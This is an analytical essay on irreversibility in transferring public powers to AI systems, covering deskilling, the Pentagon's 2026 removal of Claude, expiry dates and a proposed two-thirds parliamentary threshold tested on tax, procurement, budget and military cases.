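In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility matters even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural areas. A company that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley now, nobody can restore it after learning what it was worth. A planner who compares only the expected benefits ignores this difference and will tend to build too soon.

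The same reasoning applies to a transfer of powers. Suppose a transfer gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 with probability 0.3. If the state can undo a bad transfer, it loses only 1 before it does so. The expected values are:

- Irreversible transfer: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- Reversible transfer: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7

Reversibility is therefore worth 2.7, the probability of the bad case multiplied by the loss avoided (0.3 × 9). It is worth less when leaving causes a larger loss. If undoing the transfer meant a loss of 6, reversibility would be worth only 1.2. It is also worth less when mistakes are hard to see. If a state could leave at a loss of 1 but noticed the bad case only half the time, reversibility would be worth 1.35.

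On this calculation, a risky transfer can be worth trying if it is reversible. If the chance of success were only 45 per cent, the irreversible transfer would be worth −1, so a sensible state would refuse it, but the reversible one would still be worth 3.95.

A state can sometimes wait for better information. If a year of study would show whether the irreversible transfer is good, the state could make the transfer only if it is. Waiting is then worth 7 minus the loss from a year's delay, which is better than the immediate 4 if that loss is less than 3.

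The main objection is that delay can be irreversible too. The United Kingdom stayed out of the European Economic Community when six countries founded it in 1957. Britain applied in 1961, but France vetoed its entry twice, and by the time it joined in 1973 the members had agreed on a farm policy and a budget that suited Britain badly. Charles Kolstad made a similar point about climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which is a reason to act early, but there is also a reason to wait, because money spent on the wrong equipment can't be recovered.

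For AI, the objection is strong where people suffer lasting harm during the delay, as when claimants lose their homes while a benefits office works through a backlog. It is weaker when a government says only that other countries are moving faster, because it can often adopt the same software a year later at a lower price. A government that relies on the objection should explain what it would lose by waiting and why the loss would be permanent. If it can't, irreversibility is a good reason to treat a wrong approval as worse than a wrong refusal.

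### How an office loses the ability to go back

Some automation is easy to reverse. In 2006 Dutch voters cast about 90 per cent of their votes on voting computers. After campaigners showed on television that they could manipulate the machines, the government withdrew approval in 2007 and returned to paper ballots. This was easy because any adult can count ballots after brief training, and the country could recruit enough people for a day.

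Most official work takes skill, and skills weaken without use. A 2025 study at four Polish medical centres compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system to detect growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent within months. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But these doctors were experienced and still did some examinations without AI, whereas staff in an office that automated all its cases would get no practice. After ten years, the office might employ nobody who had ever decided a case.

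Records and procedures can also come to depend on a system. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment benefits system, the governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state still owned the system and had the right to change it, but it was short of people who knew how. An AI system could deepen this dependence if it summarised case files and the office stopped keeping notes that a person could use without it.

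An agency that can stop a system quickly may still be unable to undo the system's decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The government stopped relying on this method alone in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It later refunded the money, but it could not undo what people went through while it pursued them.

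### Claude in the US military

The best-known claim that a government could not stop using an AI system concerns Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company said in June 2024 it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks. The military used Claude within the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps identify targets. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

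*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) says that Claude went on processing targets after the ban because it was "too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove". The continued use is well supported, since two sources confirmed it to reporters for CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, which Abiri cites. But that report doesn't establish that the military was unable to stop using Claude. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026), published the day of the order, reports that the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so its use in March was still permitted.

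Removing Claude was difficult. The Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A Reuters investigation, published in Military Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), found that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because developers had written prompts and workflows with Claude's coding tool. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for military use could take 12 to 18 months. In some offices, staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

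But part of the delay was due to reluctance. Staff told Reuters that colleagues were deliberately replacing Claude slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was betting on a settlement before the deadline. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* also describes a Pentagon memo that allowed exemptions beyond six months for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

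Accounts conflict over how the Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's products ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and Maven had moved months earlier. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth exit, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. In November Michael made a narrower claim than the Pentagon had in October. When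 a television interviewer asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

If the October statement is accurate, Claude was embedded deeply enough to slow its removal but not to prevent it, and the exit took just over seven months, missing the deadline by about five weeks.

The Pentagon had made its exit harder by depending on one supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before the dispute. Michael said relying on any single supplier was a mistake. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that if Anthropic's chief executive told the military to stop using the technology, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. By May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI,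 Google and six other companies for classified systems.

These agreements allowed the military to replace Anthropic's model with others, but they did not return any work to people. The case is therefore good evidence about changing suppliers but weak evidence about returning to human decisions. Returning to human decisions would probably be harder, because planning now moves faster than a human staff of the same size could manage. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Decoder cites a Georgetown University study of Maven in which an artillery unit of 20 people did the work of 2,000 staff. Without the platform, the unit would have to find another 1,980 people or choose far fewer targets. CBS News notes that the war could still be fought without AI, but commanders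 who have planned a campaign around the faster pace are unlikely to accept fewer targets while a rival keeps that pace.

### Expiry dates, drills and retained staff

An expiry date ends a government's authority to use a system unless parliament renews it, so the system no longer stays in place by default. Legislatures sometimes let powers lapse, but more often they renew them. In March 2020 the US Congress failed to renew a section of the Patriot Act that let investigators collect business records, after renewing it repeatedly since 2006. Northern Ireland's Assembly must vote periodically on whether European rules on goods should continue to apply there, and in December 2024 it voted 48 to 36 to keep them.

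Expiry dates work badly when nobody is ready for the power to end. In 2022 the British government proposed that most of the European law copied into British law should expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided to keep it. Officials kept finding more of these laws, nearly 5,000 in all, and could not review them in time. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry date and listed about 600 laws to repeal instead. A parliament whose benefits office could no longer work without its AI system would face the same pressure to renew. An expiry date would give it the legal option to stop using the system, but somebody would also have to keep the office able to work without it.

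Drills without the AI system can help officials stay able to do the work themselves. The best evidence on what to practise comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even if they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising when instruments had failed. A drill for benefits officers should therefore have them decide difficult cases from the original documents, not just fill in the old forms.

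Ireland's health service had a much harsher test in May 2021, when criminals encrypted its computer systems. Hospitals returned to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. A review by the consultants PwC found it poorly prepared for losing all its systems at once. The attack doesn't show how much drills would have reduced the harm, and good comparisons between offices that do and don't practise are hard to find.

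A drill also needs people who can do the work. US law requires the armed forces to keep a government-run capacity for major repairs to military equipment, and generally limits contractors to half of each service's annual spending on such work. The results have been mixed. Congress's auditors reported in 2023 that only about 55 per cent of F-35 fighter aircraft were fit to fly a mission at a given time. The military was years behind in setting up its own repair workshops, partly because it lacked technical data that the manufacturers held. Retained staff are therefore of limited use unless the contract also gives them the technical records and the right to use those records.

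A finance ministry might object that keeping such staff reduces the savings from automation. In the worked example, it would be worth paying up to 2.7 for staff who made an irreversible transfer reversible at a loss of 1. An agency can test whether its staff could do this by giving them a random sample of live cases for a week each year, with the system switched off, and recording how many they decide and how many of those decisions are upheld on appeal.

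## A threshold rule for AI, tried on three cases

Legislators have begun to write AI into constitutional texts. So far they have paid more attention to the aims AI should serve than to who must agree before an AI system takes over a public power.

### What legislators have proposed

Greece's government wants to add an Article 5B to the constitution, under which AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", as translated in Associated Press' *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented the clause in May 2026 as a way to protect future generations.

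Revising the Greek constitution takes two parliaments, with an election in between. The first decides which provisions to revise, and the second settles the wording. If 180 of the 300 members back a proposal in the first parliament, 151 votes are enough in the second. If only an absolute majority backs it, the second parliament needs 180. The Greek broadcaster Skai reports that 161 members supported Article 5B in parliament's second vote on it, in September 2026. Another 95 opposed it, and 37 voted "present", which here means they had not yet taken a position. The clause therefore needs 180 votes in the next parliament, which voters will elect in spring 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

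Evripidis Stylianidis, who presented the government's proposals to the revision committee, placed the clause among the provisions that protect national identity, next to those on the Greek flag and language. According to the committee's report (2026), he also wanted an independent authority for AI and rights that people could enforce in court. The proposed wording contains neither, though he stressed that the next parliament will decide the content. As worded, the clause would give a judge little reason to stop a ministry from automating a decision, since almost any ministry can argue that its system serves the prosperity of society.

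Greece requires 180 parliamentary votes to give state powers to an international organisation, but a Greek ministry can hand similar work to an AI system without such a majority. Article 5B would not change that.

The European Parliament more directly addressed the question of who decides. On 12 November 2026 it resolved, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, The Brussels Times reports. The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. The March 2026 draft, by the Greek member Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, called AI a constitutional matter because it affects how institutions exercise public authority, but did not mention automated political decisions. The committee on constitutional affairs had added the point about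 automated decisions by the time it voted, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej.

Members also asked for new rights in the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. Every member state would probably have to ratify a change to the Charter, and Ireland might need a referendum. Voters could then decide on a text that restricts AI in government, although they aren't asked when a government starts to rely on AI. In June, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed that democratic oversight should continue from an AI system's development through its deployment.

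In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement concerned the development of AI, not its use in government. It also did not explain how to measure buy-in, and a poll, an election and a referendum could give different answers.

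Neither the Greek clause nor the 2025 statement requires a referendum or a supermajority to give public authority to AI, and the March draft of the European resolution did not either. Rozenshtein's proposal that Congress should authorise highly capable systems comes closer, but Congress could do so by ordinary law and would need a supermajority only to override a presidential veto.

### A rule in four parts

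A legislature that wanted a threshold could assemble one from the existing precedents. One version would look like this:

| Part | Content | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system makes binding decisions that involve discretion, no official can in practice refuse them, and the state could not resume the work within six months | Bars on automating discretion; the American standard against rubber stamps |
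| Threshold | Two thirds of all members of parliament must agree; with only an ordinary majority, the government may ask the voters | Germany's way of counting; Denmark's referendum |
| Later growth | The law names the decisions, goals and limits; anything beyond them needs a new vote, and approval expires after five years | Germany's patent court ruling |
| Right to sue | Anyone subject to the decisions may ask a court, before the system starts, whether the trigger applies | *Crotty* |

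The trigger applies only if all three conditions hold. If the system has no discretion, parliament has already made the choice by writing the rule. If officials can refuse a result, they have only delegated the work. And if the state can resume the work quickly, an ordinary majority can correct a mistake.

The figures of six months and two thirds do not come from a calculation. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one AI supplier with others, so a much shorter limit would cover many systems that a government could eventually do without. A two-thirds requirement usually forces a government to win over part of the opposition, and the referendum prevents a minority from blocking the transfer permanently.

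The minister would have to publish a statement, with reasons, on whether the trigger applies, as British ministers had to do for treaty changes under the 2011 Act, and a court could review that statement. Otherwise the government that wants the system would also decide whether consent is required. People who have no vote, such as asylum seekers, could also sue, because automated decisions often affect them.

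### Tax assessments that follow fixed rules

Suppose a tax office lets software assess everyone whose only income is a salary. Employers report what they paid, the software applies the rates in the statute, and taxpayers can appeal to an official.

An Irish court applying the treaty cases would get no further than asking whether the State is about to bind itself, because the tax office makes no promise to another state. German judges would ask whether the Bundestag keeps overall responsibility for the budget, which it does because it still sets the tax rates. Norway's Supreme Court would ask how much political choice the power involves and would find very little, though the Norwegian rule covers only transfers to international organisations. American purchasing rules reserve tax collection for government employees unless a statute provides otherwise, but they may not apply if the tax office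 builds the software itself.

Under the composite rule, the office would not need a special majority, because the software has no discretion. The rule gets this case right, even though no large country could go back to assessing income tax by hand within six months. Parliament keeps full control over the result, because it can change the rates whenever it likes and the software will apply the new ones.

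A threshold would do little about errors either. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one unlawful formula to hundreds of thousands of people, and a large majority in parliament could have approved that formula as easily as ministers did. Appeals, refunds and checks on samples of cases protect taxpayers better.

The check on later growth matters more here. In the third year, the office might let the software estimate the income of people who filed no return, or decide whether illness excuses a late one. Both tasks require judgment. If the office had to publish a formal decision for each new task, as Finnish authorities do, someone could notice the change and go to court before it took effect.

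### Contracts that nobody can refuse to sign

Now suppose a law gives the contract to whichever bid an AI system ranks first and requires an official to sign within a day. The system infers from past awards how much price and quality should count. Rama promised something similar when he introduced Diella.

The American rule gives the clearest answer because its list of reserved functions includes awarding contracts, but again it may not apply if the agency runs the system itself. An Irish judge could ask, as in *Costello*, whether any Irish organ can refuse to give the decision effect, and here none can. But *Costello* was about the administration of justice, and the Irish constitution has no comparable provision on road contracts.

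In Germany, section 35a would probably not apply, because it covers administrative acts and German law mostly treats the award of a public contract as a matter of private law. A single agency's purchases would not threaten constitutional identity either. Norwegian judges would not have to decide whether the transfer was minor, because a program is not an international organisation. If they did, they might consider one agency's purchases minor but not those of the whole state, since governments in rich countries spend roughly an eighth of national output on purchases.

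Under the composite rule, the law would need a two-thirds vote in parliament or a referendum if the purchasing office could no longer evaluate bids itself. A government without the votes could avoid this requirement by giving officials a real power to refuse. The rule would probably lead to few such votes, and would mainly make governments keep officials who can refuse.

A court would need evidence that officials can refuse in practice. The office could mix 40 bids with known faults, such as a missing licence, into a year's work. If the system ranked each of them first, reviewers who catch half of all faults on average would catch four or fewer less than once in ten million tests. With only ten faulty bids the test is much weaker, since the same reviewers would catch two or fewer about 5 per cent of the time.

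The government might answer that it deliberately removed officials' power to refuse, because companies were bribing them to use it. This is a serious argument in a country with corrupt procurement. But the government could require officials who refuse to do so publicly and give reasons, and have another office check each refusal. That would make bribery harder without leaving the final choice to the system or to the people who maintain it.

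### Budgets and the use of force

Suppose a parliament passes a law under which an AI system's division of public spending takes effect each year unless two thirds of members object. Setting budget priorities is a political decision by almost any definition, and the European Parliament did not want such decisions fully automated.

German constitutional law applies most directly because the eternity clause limits every amendment, whoever receives the power. If the Bundestag no longer determined overall revenue and spending, a single voter might be able to bring a complaint to the Constitutional Court. Norway's exception for minor transfers could hardly cover such a power, though the Norwegian rule is about international organisations. American rules reserve budget policy and strategy for government employees.

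An arrangement that binds nobody is harder to classify. A cabinet could ask the system for priorities every year and always adopt them. Judge Walsh reasoned in *Crotty* that a government may always follow its partners' advice, as long as it does not bind itself to do so. On that reasoning, it may also always follow a machine's advice. German judges would likewise see a Bundestag that had voted freely. The composite rule would apply only if ministers no longer had the staff to prepare a budget without the system, because then they could not in practice refuse its advice.

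The rules on military force have a similar gap. Germany's Bundestag must consent to each deployment abroad, and Ireland's constitution requires the Dáil's assent before the State takes part in a war. A government that let an AI system start a war would breach both rules. But neither rule determines who must approve each strike once parliament has agreed to the mission. American policy reserves combat and military command for government personnel, which excludes contractors but does not determine how much a commander may leave to software. Norwegian judges would surely not call a power to authorise force "slightly intrusive", but their test does not cover equipment that Norway's own forces operate.

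In January 2021, the European Parliament voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, in favour of keeping AI under human control so that people can correct or disable it, according to its press release *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. Members also wanted the EU to work towards prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons.

A requirement that a human approve every shot would hamper defences that people already accept. Warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without an order for each shot, because a sailor would be too slow. Officers decide when to switch these guns on and what they may fire at, so the guns work within limits people set beforehand. Such limits would constrain a system that chose targets across a whole country much less.

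For budgets and force, the composite rule therefore needs a further limit. Two thirds of parliament, or the voters, could let an AI system allocate part of the budget or fire weapons within fixed limits, provided a later ordinary majority can end the arrangement and the state can still make these decisions itself. No majority should be able to approve an arrangement that later majorities cannot end, because later voters need to keep their power to choose. The same reason justifies protecting elections from constitutional amendment.

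### No text, no date and no other party

A treaty has a text that judges can read, a date before which they must act, and another state that can hold the government to its promise. Adopting an AI system often involves none of these. Suppose a benefits office has 200 assessors, 15 per cent of its assessors leave each year, and it stops replacing them after it introduces an AI system. It will have about 104 assessors after four years and 89 after five. By then it will have lost more than half its assessors without dismissing anyone, and without anyone deciding that it should become unable to work without the system.

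A legislature can create some of what is missing. A published authorisation for each system would give judges a text to review. The law could set the date as the point when an office's staffing plan falls below the number of people needed to resume the work within six months. If the benefits office would need 140 assessors, it would reach that point in the third year, and Parliament would vote while more than 120 people there still knew how to decide a claim.

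No law can give a transfer to AI the other party that a treaty has. A treaty partner has a right to performance, but an AI system does not, and its supplier usually has only a claim to payment. The government can lawfully stop using the system, though it may have to pay for the rest of the contract.

This removes one of the best reasons for a high threshold. The German court required a two-thirds majority for the patent court partly because a later parliament usually cannot take back a transferred power on its own. With AI, the obstacle to taking a power back is practical, and it exists only where the office could not do its work without the system. Requiring a two-thirds majority for every use of AI in government would be stricter than the rules most constitutions set for treaties.

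### Delay, rivals, labels and bad offices

Parliaments are slow, and governments use AI widely. American federal agencies alone reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024. No legislature could hold a two-thirds vote on each, and people could wait longer for benefits while a useful system awaited approval. The trigger would exclude most uses, however, because a system that searches files or drafts letters makes no binding decisions. Parliament could also approve a class of similar systems together, or allow a short trial without a special majority. Delay would still be a drawback for the few systems the trigger covers.

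A country with such a rule might also fall behind rivals that have none, though a high threshold need not cause delay when the danger is obvious. Finland's parliament voted 188 to 8 to apply for NATO membership in May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. But if every party fears falling behind, two thirds of parliament may also approve almost anything the armed forces ask for, and the threshold would then give little protection against the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An agreement between the rivals would deal with that pressure better. The European Parliament's resolution called for such an agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies that affect global security.

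Governments can try to avoid the rule by calling a transfer something else. Denmark's government concluded that the Lisbon Treaty transferred no powers, and a ministry could similarly call its system an assistant and have an official sign every result. The best protection against relabeling is to make the trigger depend on evidence, such as staffing figures and the share of planted faults that officials catch. An agency could still cheat by warning officials when the faulty bids will arrive, so an audit office outside the government should run the tests. Determined governments would still find other ways around the rule.

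A threshold can also protect officials who decide badly. If an asylum applicant's chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case, a rule that makes it hard to replace the judges with AI prolongs the injustice. A third of parliament could block an improvement, and the applicants cannot vote. Defenders of the rule can reply that agencies could still use AI to find errors and compare officials, and could run a trial of full automation.

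That reply is incomplete. A trial may show that officials who overrule the system make more mistakes than they correct. Some applicants would then get wrong decisions because officials kept the power to refuse. The remaining argument for that power is that somebody should be able to answer for the decision. This argument is good when the law requires a judgment about hardship or danger, but weak when it requires a calculation of arrears.

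### An ordinary statute that expires

Most of these objections are weaker against a milder rule. Parliament could require an ordinary statute for every system that makes discretionary decisions, and let each statute lapse after three years unless a majority renews it.

The earlier example of a nine-member committee shows how much this could achieve. Its members judged correctly 60 per cent of the time, and good and bad proposals were equally likely. Suppose they vote again after three years and, having watched the system at work, are right 75 per cent of the time. By simple majority, they would renew 95.1 per cent of the good systems and 4.9 per cent of the bad ones. The table compares the result with a single vote under a higher threshold.

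| Rule | Good systems still in use | Bad systems still in use |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, five of nine | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| One vote, six of nine | 48.3% | 9.9% |
| One vote, seven of nine | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| Two votes three years apart, five of nine each time | 69.8% | 1.3% |

On these assumptions, the expiry date removes more bad systems than a seven-vote requirement and keeps three times as many good ones. But the assumptions are favourable to the expiry date. Members may learn little if the agency controls the evidence, or may vote with their party again. Bad systems also do harm for three years before they stop.

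If the office has lost its assessors by the second vote, members may have to renew every system, and 26.7 per cent of the bad ones stay in use. A single vote at a higher threshold would have stopped more of them.

Other mild rules have different weaknesses. A public register imposes little burden, but it only informs people. A second majority vote after the next election, which Sweden requires for constitutional amendments, gives voters a say without giving a minority a veto, but the country may have to wait four years. A statute could also reserve some functions for officials, as American law does when it bars contractors from certain work, but an ordinary majority could later remove the restriction.

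An expiring statute is therefore enough for most discretionary systems while the office can still do the work itself. The case for a two-thirds vote or a referendum is strongest when a government wants to give up that ability, for example by dismissing the remaining assessors or no longer training new ones. This decision may come years after the system started, when parliament would know much more about how well it works.
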